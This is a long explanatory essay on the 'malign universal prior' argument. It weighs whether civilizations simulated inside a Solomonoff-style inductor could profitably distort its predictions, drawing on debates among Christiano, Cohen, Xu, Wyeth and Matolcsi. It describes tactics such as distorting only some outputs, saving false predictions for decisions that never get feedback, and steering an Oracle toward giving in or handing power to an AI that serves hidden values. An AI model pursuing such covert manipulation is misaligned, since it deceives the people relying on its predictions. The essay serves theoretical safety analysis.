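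Wyeth wasn't sure whether the civilization shortens the directions by more bits than its extra physics adds, but thought any net saving must be small. The civilization's laws produce intelligent life that spreads through its whole universe, so a program that contains those laws needs few further bits to describe intelligence. An honest program could include the same laws just to get that description, then use it to find intelligent observers in the target's universe. The extra physics would add as many bits as it does for the civilization, and the description would shorten the directions by a similar amount.

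If this works, neither side can have a large advantage. The weak point is the sensor, because a definition of intelligence helps a program find the inhabited planet but doesn't specify how a particular camera stores its pictures. Christiano expects such details to make the intended model long.

Wyeth lists eight conditions that have to hold for the manipulation to work. The first six concern the civilization and its universe:

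- The universe must have a short description.
- Intelligent life must evolve there. If the program's author had to write intelligence into the code, it would be simpler to use that code to find the target directly.
- Life must probably evolve fairly early, because a late moment may take many bits to specify. Wyeth credits this point to Abram Demski. Round numbers and trigger patterns may avoid the problem, but Wyeth suspects that simple solutions end up having to describe intelligence in the code.
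- The civilization must care a great deal about influencing other universes.
- It must have a lot of computing power.
- It may have to coordinate with other civilizations that want influence.
- The target's universe must be computable, and preferably simple.
- The target must be able to reason about the civilization, probably only approximately.

Even if all eight hold, Wyeth thinks the civilization wouldn't start far ahead and would lose weight over time.

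In the comments on Xu's post, Kosoy traces the civilization's lead to bridge rules, the instructions that connect a description of a universe to one observer's data. Kosoy has worked on a form of induction whose hypotheses describe a universe without choosing an observer, and expects that civilizations would no longer have an astronomical advantage under it. An inductor could then protect itself with a confidence threshold, consulting a person whenever two sufficiently plausible hypotheses disagree.

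Christiano agreed that this would remove one of the civilization's advantages, but doubted that it would be enough. A threshold stops helping if the civilization has more than 99.9999999% of the weight, so the intended model's weight must be within about 30 bits of the civilization's. By Xu's guesses, the importance saving alone is 30 to 40 bits.

### Penalizing slow programs

Speed priors penalize running time as well as length, which can change the odds. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) studies one that gives a program of length L the weight 2^(−L)/t, where t is the number of steps it takes to print the string. This is the same as adding log₂ t bits to the program's length.

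A civilization's program that takes 10^30 times as many steps as its rival therefore loses about 100 bits relative to it. Only the ratio matters, so if the intended model and the civilization's program both take 10^120 steps, each loses 399 bits and r stays the same. If the civilization waits until step 10^70 of a universe like ours, with each step lasting one Planck time, its program must run for about a billion times as many steps as have passed so far. If every step takes the same amount of computing, the program loses only 30 more bits by waiting.

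Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the original speed prior in 2002. Filan and colleagues show that, up to a constant factor, it gives a program of length L and running time t the weight 2^(−2L)/t, so each extra bit of length divides the weight by four. Under this prior, a program 50 bits shorter than its rival has the same weight if it takes about 10^30 times as long to run. Under the version that Filan and colleagues propose, the weights are equal if it takes about 10^15 times as long.

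They also prove that if some program can print the first n symbols of a record within a certain number of steps, then programs whose running time grows faster than that number contribute a share of the prediction that approaches zero as n grows. If a pattern in the Game of Life spreads in all directions, a program that updates every occupied cell has to do more work at every step, so a statistical predictor that does the same amount of work for each bit will eventually outweigh it. However, the theorem doesn't specify how long the record must be, and an intended model that computes an expanding universe is outweighed in the same way.

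Under a speed penalty, the most serious rivals are therefore fast approximations, but these may take many more bits to write down. Christiano argued that this gives reasoners inside programs a new advantage. Suppose the physics of some universe takes 1,000 bits to describe, and a fast approximation that predicts equally well takes 10,000. A program containing people who discover the physics and then work out the approximation needs little more than 1,000 bits. If their work makes the program run 10^30 times as long, the speed penalty adds about 100 bits, so it is still about 8,900 bits ahead of the approximation written out directly. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a logarithmic penalty matters little when the faster program is much longer.

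Cohen replied that a search procedure without goals could also find the approximation, and should take fewer bits to describe than reasoners who also plan to deceive. Christiano asked for an example that no goal-directed reasoner would beat in length or speed. Cohen suggested that some powerful search methods have short descriptions, but didn't have a specific one in mind. Christiano thought that a speed penalty would rule out goal-directed reasoners only if it were so steep that simplicity hardly counted.

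### How distortion uses up weight

Once the target sees a distorted prediction fail, the probability of the programs that printed it falls to zero. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) explains that, under Bayes' rule, a hypothesis with probability zero stays at zero whatever the evidence, so those programs are permanently excluded.

A civilization can make its weight last longer by distorting the output of only some of its programs. Suppose it is 30 bits ahead of the intended model and prints the wrong bit in programs that hold 99% of its weight. The inductor then gives the wrong bit a probability of about 99%. When the true bit arrives, the civilization loses that 99%, or 6.6 bits, so it can do this four times before most of its lead is gone. If it makes the inductor only 90% confident in the wrong bit, it loses 3.3 bits each time and can do this about nine times, and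 at 50% confidence it loses one bit each time and can do this about thirty times.

A theorem of Solomonoff's limits the total. Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2007), in *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*, state it for a sequence that follows a deterministic process μ. If K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program for μ, then

Σ (1 − M(next symbol | past symbols)) ≤ K(μ) ln 2,

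where the sum runs over the whole infinite sequence and each term is the probability that the inductor fails to give to the true next symbol. If the shortest program for μ takes 1,000 bits, these probabilities add up to at most 693. The limit includes innocent mistakes as well as deliberate distortions. For random processes, a similar theorem limits the expected sum of the squared differences between the inductor's probabilities and the true ones.

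The same reasoning gives a limit in terms of r. Suppose the intended model is the civilization's only rival and predicts every bit correctly. It holds 1/(1 + r) of the weight, so the inductor always gives the true continuation, however long, at least that probability. The total probability the civilization can shift to wrong predictions, summed over all bits, is therefore at most ln(1 + r), or 20.8 for a lead of 30 bits. A civilization with that lead holds 99.9999999% of the weight but could make the inductor confidently wrong at most about twenty times.

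Chernov and colleagues add a bound on the errors an inductor can still make after seeing some data. It depends on the number of bits needed to describe μ to someone who already has the data, plus a constant and the bits needed to describe the data's length. Their example is a sequence that repeats a single complicated picture forever. The general theorem allows about 6.3 million errors, because the picture may contain that many bits, but the new bound allows only a small number once the inductor has seen the picture.

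A target gets similar protection if a short rule can recover the intended model from its record. This is difficult because the rule would have to distinguish the intended model from the civilization's programs, which fit the record equally well.

None of these theorems guarantees that a particular prediction will be accurate. Chernov and colleagues point out that the prior covers so many possible processes that one can't say anything useful about its accuracy at a given moment. One commenter on Wyeth's post cited the limit on total error as evidence that a time-limited version of the prior is safe to use. Another replied that a program with goals can stay well below the limit and wait as long as it likes before making the false prediction that helps it most. Twenty errors in a billion predictions is an excellent record, but an important decision could depend on one of those twenty.

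John Wentworth, reviewing Xu's post, drew a more reassuring conclusion from Solomonoff's theorem. With enough data, the inductor predicts as well as the best program in any computable world. Wentworth argued that a civilization can't keep long-term influence over those predictions, because each distortion permanently reduces the civilization's weight. He suggested giving the inductor a lot of data before asking it for any output, but acknowledged that nobody can compute how much would be enough.

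Christiano replied that a civilization can save its distortions for important decisions on which the inductor never gets feedback. Suppose a government asks what will happen if it builds a dam, and the civilization makes the inductor predict a collapse. The government doesn't build the dam, so no observation contradicts the prediction and the civilization keeps all its weight.

Wentworth also described an exception to the theorem, which assumes that a computable process produces the data. The inductor itself is uncomputable, so the assumption fails if the world contains a second inductor or responds to what the first one predicts. In such a world, a distorted prediction may come true. If the inductor predicts a bank run and depositors believe it, they may withdraw their money and cause the run, and the civilization loses nothing by distorting the prediction. A civilization that wants to change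 decisions will often face this kind of world, because what the target decides can affect what its sensors record next.

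## What control over the decision would be worth

A civilization that controlled a prediction completely would still gain only what the decision could bring it. As an illustration, write the value of full control over one target as

V = R × d × w × u.

- R is the amount of resources whose use depends on the decision, as a multiple of everything the civilization can reach at home.
- d is how much better those resources would serve the civilization if it had control, as a share of the most they could do for it.
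- w is the value it places on a unit of resources in the target's universe, relative to a unit at home.
- u is the chance that the decision really rests on the prior.

A V of 0.01 means that full control is worth as much to the civilization as 1% of its own resources, if it values all its resources equally. It can expect to gain less if it controls only part of the prediction.

### From stakes to value

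A decision about who may settle space would have a very large R, far larger than a decision about next year's harvest. *How to make the future better* points out that almost all the resources anyone will ever use lie outside the solar system, and that how countries, companies or individuals divide them could shape the future for a very long time.

Greater wealth makes an attempt possible but doesn't make it more worthwhile, because R is relative to what the civilization already has. Xu and Christiano expect the most capable manipulators to live in universes with far more computing power than the target's. An attempt takes a tiny share of such a civilization's resources, but the gain is also tiny relative to those resources. If its universe can support 10^30 times as many minds as the target's, R is at most 10^-30.

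The factor d depends on what would happen otherwise. In *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, Matolcsi imagines that a neighbouring alien civilization demands territory and humanity consults an Oracle, an AI that only makes predictions. People ask it whether their president will approve, ten years later, of having gone to war or of having given in. Humanity would very probably win a war, but the Oracle concludes that it is probably in a simulation whose makers prefer the aliens' values, so it predicts approval for giving in.

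Suppose the simulators get 50% of what they could want from the territory if the aliens hold it and 40% if humans do. If humanity would otherwise have fought, control is worth 10% of the territory's potential, so d is 10%. If there was already a 70% chance that humanity would give in, d falls to 3%. Matolcsi thinks all simulators would share an interest in a more drastic decision, handing power to an AI that works out what simulators value and then serves those values. That would give a much higher d, though the civilizations would have to share the proceeds.

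The civilization's concern for other universes, w, can be zero or any positive number. Wyeth, who suspects that such concern is a mistake, would presumably expect a wise civilization to set w near zero. In the story Christiano told Cohen, the inhabitants consider that the inductor may live in a more meaningful universe than their own, which would put w above 1. Inhabitants may also disagree about w. If one in a thousand has a w of 1 and the rest have a w of zero, the average is 0.001. But if that minority controls its share of the resources, it can evaluate an attempt using a w of 1 and a thousandth of the budget.

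*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* has an example that shows what u measures. A person will think for a year in a sealed room, and people outside use an inductor to predict what the person will say. Their decision rests on the prior only if they act on the prediction before the person comes out. If they wait, the civilization gains nothing by distorting the prediction.

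### A program and a forecast

Xu's example of a decision worth manipulating is the target's choice of which program to write and run next. A civilization could steer the target towards a program that serves the civilization's values, or even one that recreates the civilization inside the target's universe. Three bits are enough to settle a choice among eight programs, and if the chosen program is an AI that goes on to direct everything within reach, they also determine how a universe is used.

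*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* also discusses a more extreme case that Christiano suggested. As a desperate long shot, humanity might use the prior to construct a utility function, a numerical ranking of outcomes, that would control the entire future. Xu expects this function to represent the values of some simulated universe, perhaps with a fraction of human values mixed in if civilizations can bargain across universes.

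A shipping company might point a camera at a harbour and use the predicted record to decide whether to spend a billion dollars on new ships. A billion dollars is about a hundred-thousandth of the world's yearly output, and the same share of the world's yearly energy use is about 6 × 10^15 joules. The Sun will give off about 6 × 10^43 joules over the next five billion years. A program that decided how to use that one star's energy would therefore control about 10^28 times as much energy as the company's forecast, although each decision might depend on only three predicted bits.

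In the following illustration, the civilization has the resources of 10^15 Sun-like stars, and the program determines how an equal amount is used. In both cases, d is a half and u is 1%.

| Concern for the target's universe, w | V of the program | V of the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 5 × 10^-45 |
| 1 | 0.5% | 5 × 10^-46 |
| One thousandth | 5 × 10^-6 | 5 × 10^-49 |
| One billionth | 5 × 10^-12 | 5 × 10^-55 |
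| 0 | 0 | 0 |

Even a civilization that cares very little about other universes would gain far more from the program than a devoted one would from the forecast.

V could be somewhat higher if the civilization also used its new position to influence the prior from the target's universe. Xu thinks this might have a strong cumulative effect or none, since a program's weight falls exponentially with its length and an extra universe may add little.

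### What the civilization gives up at home

The opportunity cost of an attempt is the value of the best thing the civilization could have done with the same resources. For example, the critic who raised the computational burden objection suggested simulating happy copies of the inhabitants. Suppose that computing a target's record takes 10^30 operations. At Bostrom's high estimate of 10^17 operations per second for a human brain, the same computing could simulate one person for about 300,000 years, or roughly 4,000 lifetimes. A civilization that wants as many happy lives as possible gives up those lifetimes, while one that would have left the computer idle gives up nothing.

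The cost in value therefore depends on how much the last resources add at home. The table shows three possibilities:

| How value at home grows with resources | Value lost by spending 1% | Value lost by spending half |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion | 1% | 50% |
| With the square root | 0.5% | 29% |
| Levels off | 0.001% | 0.1% |

In the last row, an amount x has value x/(x + s), where s is the amount that provides half of the greatest possible value. The civilization has 1,000 times s, so it could spend half of what it has and lose only about 0.1% of the value.

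Diminishing returns at home make an attempt more attractive only if they don't extend to the target's universe. Suppose the civilization in the last row values each universe separately, perhaps because it wants its art to exist in all of them. If the target's universe has none of its art yet, the first resources it gains there are worth about a million times as much as the same amount added at home, so w is about a million. But if the civilization wants a certain number of happy lives and doesn't mind where they are, it already has nearly all it wants, so more lives in the target's universe add as little as more lives at home, and w stays near 1.

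When value is proportional to resources, none of this applies, and a civilization that uses 1% of its resources loses 1% of the value, however rich it is.

While a civilization is still spreading through space, it could use a given amount of energy to reach much more energy. If it spends that energy on other universes instead, it gives up everything it would have reached. It can avoid most of this loss by waiting until it has finished expanding, as long as it can still write to its channels on time.

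### Would anyone rely on the prior?

Mikulik doubted that anyone would act on the true prior, which is a doubt about u. He allowed one exception, an AI that reasons abstractly about the prior and is naive enough not to worry about manipulation, even though it would have to consider it explicitly. He also supposed that, among so many civilizations, a few might try to influence the prior by mistake.

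Xu describes how u could fall almost to zero everywhere. If people refuse to use the prior because they conclude that civilizations can manipulate it, that is evidence that people in other universes will reason the same way. Nobody would then use the prior for decisions, so nobody would have a reason to spend anything on influencing it.

In the discussion of *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, nostalgebraist suggested that the opposite could happen, with everyone using the prior and nobody manipulating it. Manipulation uses up resources, and a civilization that relies on the prior itself might expect others who reason as it does to make the same choice, so deciding to manipulate them would in effect mean being manipulated too. If it expected to gain 0.5% of its resources' value this way and lose 1%, it would do better to abstain. The participant nostalgebraist was replying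 to agreed, but had earlier raised the possibility that large parts of reality have powerful but naive inhabitants. A civilization that could identify them could manipulate them with little risk of being manipulated in return.

Xu makes an exception for universes with extremely abundant computation. People there might be able to base decisions on a close approximation of the prior as soon as somebody discovered it, perhaps before anyone had noticed the danger. Such universes probably also have a large R, which would make them more attractive targets. However, a civilization with less computation couldn't simulate them and would have to rely on reasoning.

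A few careless targets may be enough to make manipulation worthwhile. Suppose that u is 50% for one target in a million, and that it is one in a trillion for all the others. A civilization whose survey can identify the careless targets can use 50% for them, but one whose survey can't must use the average, which is about one in two million.

Matolcsi's Oracle makes reasonable guesses about which simulators exist, perhaps with the help of a few simulations, rather than running Solomonoff induction. If such guesses are enough, u should include everyone who consults such a predictor, and u could be far higher than Mikulik thought. Wyeth, however, is unsure whether the argument applies to the approximations a real robot would use.

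A target can also consult a manipulated predictor without following it. Matolcsi blames the Oracle's failure mainly on people asking for probabilities when they cared about expected value, which weights each possibility by how much depends on it. Suppose the Oracle puts 99.9% of its probability on small simulations in which giving in earns approval, and 0.1% on ordinary reality, in which war works out better. If a million times as much depends on the decision in ordinary reality, the weighted stakes favour war by about a thousand to one. People who weigh the stakes this way would choose war, so the simulators would gain nothing despite controlling almost all of the prediction.

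The simulators could still sway such a target by offering it something valuable in their own universe. Matolcsi regards this as a fair deal rather than a trick, and the simulators would have to subtract the value of what they offered from their gain.

### Beliefs that depend on the civilization's choice

A civilization may be unable to influence even a target that acts on every prediction. Suppose the civilization wants the target to expect a certain outcome. Let P₁ be the probability the target gives that outcome if the civilization tries to manipulate the prior, and P₀ the probability if it doesn't. The attempt can influence the target only if P₁ differs from P₀.

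As nostalgebraist pointed out, a target that reasons only about civilizations in general fails this test. If it gives the outcome a probability of 40% because it believes manipulation is common, P₁ and P₀ are both 40%. If the target instead checks whether this civilization has committed to the attempt, P₀ might be 10% and P₁ 90%.

An exact inductor would always meet this condition if the civilization's programs had any weight, because the prior consists of what programs print, and the inhabitants' choice is part of what their program computes. Christiano's argument concerns targets that only reason about the prior, and he conceded that the project fails if the civilization can't influence those targets' beliefs about the prior. He suggested that the civilization could meet the condition by committing itself early enough for the target to take the commitment into account, or by being so predictable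 that the target's expectations match what it does. He also suggested that the target might be able to simulate the civilization.

The civilization must also regard this kind of dependence as a reason to act. Under some decision theories, it should do so whenever its choice and the target's belief are correlated, and under others, only if the choice causes the belief. Christiano noted that if only a small fraction of agents accept this reason, their programs have correspondingly less weight. If no agents accept it, the argument fails.

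The gain also depends on the target's policy. A commenter on *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* argued that a civilization will copy a target's observations only if it expects to influence the target, so a target that would never give in removes the incentive. Another commenter doubted that anyone could adopt such a policy, since an agent needs beliefs to choose actions and could ignore manipulated beliefs only if it recognized them. To the agent, they would seem like any other beliefs about the world.

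Christiano told Cohen he was most uncertain about whether any sophisticated civilization would be motivated to manipulate the prior. He thought the answer might depend on the kind of inductor and how long it has to reason, since these determine whether the inductor's prediction is connected in the right way to the civilization's decisions.

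## Setting the costs against the gains

An attempt on one target is worth making if

V × r/(1 + r) > C.

The left side is V, the value of full control over the decision, multiplied by the share of the prediction that the civilization would control. C is the value the civilization gives up by using resources on this target's portion of the survey, the computing that reproduces the target's record, and the output channel. V and C must be in the same units, so both are expressed as shares of the value of everything the civilization can reach. If theLAST resources a civilization uses would add little value at home, C should therefore reflect that small loss of value rather than the amount of resources used.

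The rule treats the gain as proportional to the civilization's share of the prediction, but many decisions change only when the prediction crosses a threshold. Suppose a company will order ships only if it thinks demand is more likely than not to rise, and the civilization's rivals give a rise a 20% chance. The civilization then needs more than 37.5% of the weight to change the decision, and gains nothing from a smaller share. Across many targets whose predictions start at different points, a small share will change a roughly proportional fraction of decisions, so the rule works better as an average than for a single case.

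### Attempting it only some of the time

The civilization could also decide at random whether to act. In Christiano's example, it acts with a probability of 1%, which divides the expected cost by 100 and loses about 7 bits of weight. Christiano doubted that a civilization would want to give up even those 7 bits, and mentioned the figure to show how little an attempt could cost.

Cohen objected that this lowers the benefit along with the cost. If a pair of shoes costs $100, more than Cohen is willing to pay, buying them with 1% probability lowers the expected price to $1, but Cohen also gets the shoes only one time in a hundred.

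Christiano agreed that the civilization's weight falls in proportion to its probability of acting, but replied that its influence doesn't. Suppose that when the civilization is certain to act, its programs have 1,000 times the weight of the intended model and so control 99.9% of the prediction. If it halves its probability of acting, its expected cost also halves, but its programs still have 500 times the weight and control 99.8%. At a probability of 1%, the expected cost falls to 1% of the original, while its programs have ten times the weight of the intended model and control 91% of the prediction.

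Cohen then asked how flipping a coin between two policies could produce more value than the policies themselves. In most decisions it can't. In Cohen's earlier example, a gambler chooses between a lever that always pays 0.9 and one that is equally likely to pay 0 or 1. A sensible gambler takes the 0.9 and has no reason to flip a coin and then act as if the second lever were certain to pay 1.

Christiano answered that the target is reasoning about a randomized program, so the weight it gives the civilization's preferred string is proportional to the probability that the civilization writes it. But the prediction is a ratio of weights, which changes little when one weight is much larger than the other. Take r = 1,000, V = 1 and C = 0.1. Always acting is worth 0.90 after costs and never acting is worth 0. Acting on a coin flip is worth 0.95, rather than the average of 0.45, because the civilization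 keeps 99.8% of the prediction and its expected cost is only 0.05.

Cohen's broader complaint was that Christiano kept replacing goal-directed behaviour with random choice. In Christiano's story, a civilization that cares 1% as much about other universes as about its own might act 1% of the time as if it cared only about other universes. Cohen thought this an unusual model of an agent. Christiano replied that a civilization that wants influence could choose to randomize, so a competent one should do at least as well as if it did.

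### The best probability

Neither of them worked out how often a civilization should act. The following calculation is an illustration. If the civilization acts with probability p, its odds are pr and its expected cost is pC, so its net gain is

V × pr/(1 + pr) − pC.

Increasing p by a small amount adds control worth Vr/(1 + pr)² per unit of p, and adds C to the expected cost. The two balance when

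p = (√(Vr/C) − 1)/r.

If this is above 1, the civilization should always act. If it is zero or below, the civilization should never act, so acting at all requires Vr > C. When the best p lies between 0 and 1, the net gain is (√V − √(C/r))². The cost appears here only as C/r, so each extra bit of lead has the same effect as halving the cost.

The next table sets V, the value of full control, to 1, so a C of 10 means that an attempt takes ten times the resources that full control is worth. If a civilization values full control at a thousandth of its resources, such an attempt would take 1% of them.

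| Odds r | Cost C | Best p | Share of the prediction | Net gain | Net gain from always acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.099 | 99% | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.009 | 90% | 0.81 | −9.0 |
| 2^-20 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.1 |

In the first row, the civilization should act about one time in ten. In the second, an attempt costs far more than it could ever bring in, but a civilization that makes the attempt in nine runs out of a thousand still has a net gain. In the third, the civilization starts 20 bits behind its rivals. Acting 1% of the time would cut its cost from 0.1 to 0.001, but it would also cut its share from about one millionth to one hundred-millionth, so the cost would still be about 100,000 times the gain.

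Cohen and Christiano were therefore each right about a different range of r:

| Odds r | Always act if C is below | Act sometimes if C is between that and |
|---|---|---|
| 1/1,000 | 0.000998 V | 0.001 V |
| 1 | 0.25 V | V |
| 1,000 | 0.000998 V | 1,000 V |
| 1 billion | 10^-9 V | 1 billion V |

When r is far below 1, control is almost exactly proportional to weight, and randomizing whether to act is the best policy only in a very narrow range of costs. This is Cohen's case of the shoes. When r is far above 1, most of the civilization's weight is surplus, and the civilization can give up much of that weight to save resources. If Wyeth is right that the civilization has no large lead, r is never far above 1 and randomizing saves little.

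The calculation also bears on Cohen's complaint about dice. Suppose r is 1,000, C is 0.1, and the civilization's concern for the target's universe falls to a hundredth of what it was, so that V is 0.01. The best p then falls from 0.099 to 0.009, but the civilization still controls 90% of the prediction. An agent that only maximizes its expected gain would thus behave much as Christiano described, acting rarely because it cares little, but this depends on its being 1,000 times ahead.

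### What a random policy requires

Randomizing, like any other attempt, works only if the target's beliefs respond to the civilization's policy. A random policy requires slightly more, because the target must respond to the probability p itself. If the target assumes that one civilization in ten makes the attempt, and never checks this one, it makes the same prediction whether p is 0.1 or 0, so the best p is 0.

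The source of the randomness also matters. Christiano had in mind a program that reads random bits, some of which determine the civilization's choice. In a deterministic universe such as the Game of Life, the inhabitants can draw lots, but only one result will occur. An exact inductor gives them their full odds if the draw favours an attempt and nothing otherwise. Before the draw, a 1% chance of acting is worth exactly 1% as much as acting for certain, so Cohen's objection holds however large r is. The objection fails again if the target only reasons about the civilization and can't predict the draw, since the target must allow for both results.

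When C is larger than V, the civilization also needs a way to commit itself in advance. In the second row of the table of cases, the inhabitants who draw the unlucky lot must spend 10 to obtain control worth 0.9, so once they have seen the result, they would do better to stop. If everyone in that position stops, no program prints the record and the civilization has no influence. The first row doesn't have this problem, because the inhabitants who draw the unlucky lot spend 0.1 and would lose 0.99 by stopping.

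Finally, drawing lots saves only the resources that the civilization would use after the draw. If it completes the survey first, it has to do so in every run. It could instead draw lots first and survey only when it goes ahead, but then it would have to choose p before it knew much about r or V. A small pilot survey before the draw would be a reasonable compromise.

### A worked balance

Comparing C with V requires estimates from all the earlier parts of the plan. For example, suppose the civilization with 10^15 Sun-like stars makes the whole effort for a single target.

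| Part of C | What it pays for | Share of what the civilization has |
|---|---|---|
| Survey | 10^18 years of effort, out of 10^25 | 10^-7 |
| Record | 10^36 operations, out of 10^93 | 10^-57 |
| Channel | A billion Planck-energy events, with a trillionth of the accelerator's energy going into them | 3 × 10^-29 |

The total is about one ten-millionth, almost all of it from the survey. Adding the three shares assumes that losing 1% of one resource means losing 1% of the value of everything, which if anything overstates the loss.

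Suppose the decision is which program the target will run. V was 0.5% for that decision if the civilization cares equally about both universes. The civilization then breaks even if it controls 0.002% of the prediction, which is the share it controls when it is nearly 16 bits behind its rivals.

On Cohen's figures, it would be 31 bits behind the direct program. Its expected gain would be 2.3 × 10^-12, or about 1/43,000 of the cost. This result depends on counting the survey as part of the cost. A civilization that had already studied the users of the prior out of curiosity would only have to check one target, which took 10^10 years of effort in the earlier illustration, or 10^-15 of its total. The same gain would then be more than 2,000 times the remaining cost.

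### Which inputs reverse the result

The first row of the next table uses the same civilization and target, with r set to 1 so that the civilization controls half of the prediction. Each other row changes one input.

| Input changed | Expected gain | Cost | Attempt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 × 10^-3 | 10^-7 | Yes |
| **Odds:** 15 bits behind | 1.5 × 10^-7 | 10^-7 | Yes, barely |
| **Odds:** 31 bits behind | 2.3 × 10^-12 | 10^-7 | No |
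| **Difference control makes:** 3%, down from 50% | 1.5 × 10^-4 | 10^-7 | Yes |
| **Concern for the target's universe:** one thousandth | 2.5 × 10^-6 | 10^-7 | Yes |
| **Concern for the target's universe:** one billionth | 2.5 × 10^-12 | 10^-7 | No |
| **Stakes:** the shipping forecast | 2.5 × 10^-46 | 10^-7 | No |
| **Reliance on the prior:** one in a trillion, down from 1% | 2.5 × 10^-13 | 10^-7 | No |
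| **Survey:** 10,000 times the effort | 2.5 × 10^-3 | 10^-3 | Yes |
| **Survey:** 100,000 times the effort | 2.5 × 10^-3 | 10^-2 | No |
| **Record:** a century of the Earth in steps of 10^-20 seconds | 2.5 × 10^-3 | 10^-7 | Yes |
| **Record:** a century of the Earth at neutrino resolution | 2.5 × 10^-3 | 0.13 | No |
| **Channel:** a million times the energy | 2.5 × 10^-3 | 10^-7 | Yes |
| **Channel:** changes to society that lose 1% of the value at home | 2.5 × 10^-3 | 10^-2 | No |
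| **Beliefs:** the target's don't respond to the policy | 0 | 10^-7 | No |

The gain starts out 25,000 times as large as the cost, so a single input would have to change a great deal to reverse the result. The civilization's concern, its odds and the target's reliance on the prior could easily change that much, since they are uncertain by factors of millions or more. The energy for the channel is uncertain too, but it could be 10^20 times higher and still be a small part of the total. The channel reverses the result only if Cohen is right that the inhabitants would have to reshape their society.

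Smaller changes can also combine. If the civilization cares a hundredth as much about the target's universe, the decision is a hundredth as likely to rest on the prior, and the survey takes ten times the effort, the ratio of gain to cost falls by a factor of 100,000 and the attempt is no longer worthwhile.

A larger lead can reverse some of the answers in the last column. Suppose the target's record requires a century of the Earth at neutrino resolution, which would take 13% of the civilization's resources. With a lead of ten bits, the civilization does best by making the attempt in about one run out of 200. It would then control 84% of the prediction and use an expected 0.07% of its resources, for a net gain of 0.35%. It would have to commit firmly to this policy, because in each run where it makes the attempt, it uses 26 times what full control is worth.

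Uncertainty about r favours an attempt when C is this low. If the civilization thinks it is probably hopelessly far behind but gives a 1% chance to being far ahead, it can expect to control about 1% of the prediction, which is worth 5 × 10^-5, or 500 times the cost. On the figures in the first row, even a one in 20,000 chance of being far ahead would be enough to justify an attempt. The same reasoning applies to nostalgebraist's objection that the survey can't produce a usable list of targets. With r at 1, a 99.99% chance that the objection is correct still leaves an expected gain of 2.5 × 10^-7, which exceeds the cost. The attempt stops being worthwhile only if the civilization is almost certain that the survey will fail, or if it refuses on principle to pursue such unlikely gains.

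Cohen estimates that few civilizations would attempt the manipulation. If an attempt takes only a ten-millionth of a civilization's resources, most of their reluctance would have to come from a lack of interest or low odds of success, rather than from the resources required.

### One target or many

In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Xu answers the computational burden objection by arguing that a civilization can spread a fairly fixed cost over many universes. The effect on the total gain depends on r, the odds the civilization would have if it gave all its weight to one target. If it divides its weight equally among N targets, each worth V, its odds at each target are r/N, and its total gain is V × Nr/(N + r). The table gives this total as a multiple of V.

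| Number of targets N | r = 1/1,000 | r = 1,000 | r = 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 1 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 500 | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 0.001 | 999 | 999,000 |
| 1 billion | 0.001 | 1,000 | 500 million |

The total rises with the number of targets until that number is about as large as r, then levels off. A civilization that is behind its rivals gains no more from a billion targets than from one. Xu's answer therefore helps only a civilization that already has a large lead.

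The civilization can divide its weight among N targets by computing every target's record and writing each to a different channel, which takes N times as much computation as a single record. Alternatively, it can use the program's random input to pick one target in each run and compute only that target's record. Each target still gets the same weight, because one run in N picks it. The search also takes less work, because Christiano's method of sampling universes at random until an important inductor turns up has to find only one target per run.

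Suppose r is a billion, there are a million targets, and each record costs 2V. Producing a record for every target would bring in about a million V and cost two million V. Choosing one target at random and producing only its record would bring in the same million V but cost only 2V. Either way, the lead for each target falls by 20 bits, from 30 to 10. In a deterministic universe the program has no random input, so the civilization would have to produce every record or settle for fewer targets.

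The civilization can therefore use its lead in more than one way. With a 30-bit lead, it could use 10 bits to divide its weight among about a thousand targets and another 10 to make the attempt in only one run out of a thousand. It would still be 10 bits ahead at each target and control 99.9% of each prediction.

In Matolcsi's *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, a civilization can gain weight directly by running more short simulations of the Oracle. If one simulation gives the civilization odds of ρ and uses resources c, then k simulations give it odds of kρ and use kc. The formula for p gives the best k, with ρ in place of r and c in place of C, except that k can be as large as the civilization's resources allow. For example, let ρ be one in a million, c be 10^-12 of the civilization's resources and V be 1%. The civilization should then run 99 million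 simulations, which would take about 0.01% of its resources and give it 99% of the prediction. It can therefore overcome low starting odds by using more resources, but under the Solomonoff prior this works only until its copies occupy the places that short programs would read.

Other civilizations that want to influence the same target reduce r, because their weight counts among the rivals. Xu considers the objection that civilizations with opposing aims would cancel out, so they wouldn't try. One reply is that a single simple universe may hold most of the weight at any given target. Another is that 100 equally influential civilizations could each act with a probability of 1%, and each would then expect to get a hundredth of the resources at stake. If V is 1, C is 0.1, and they are all far ahead of the intended model, each would lose 0.09 by always acting but gain 0.009 by acting 1% of the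 time. Any one of them could gain about 0.40 by always acting while the others kept to 1%, so the arrangement depends on each expecting the others to reason as it does. Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that such civilizations would bargain early in their histories to avoid this waste, and would then use only enough resources to outweigh the remaining programs together.
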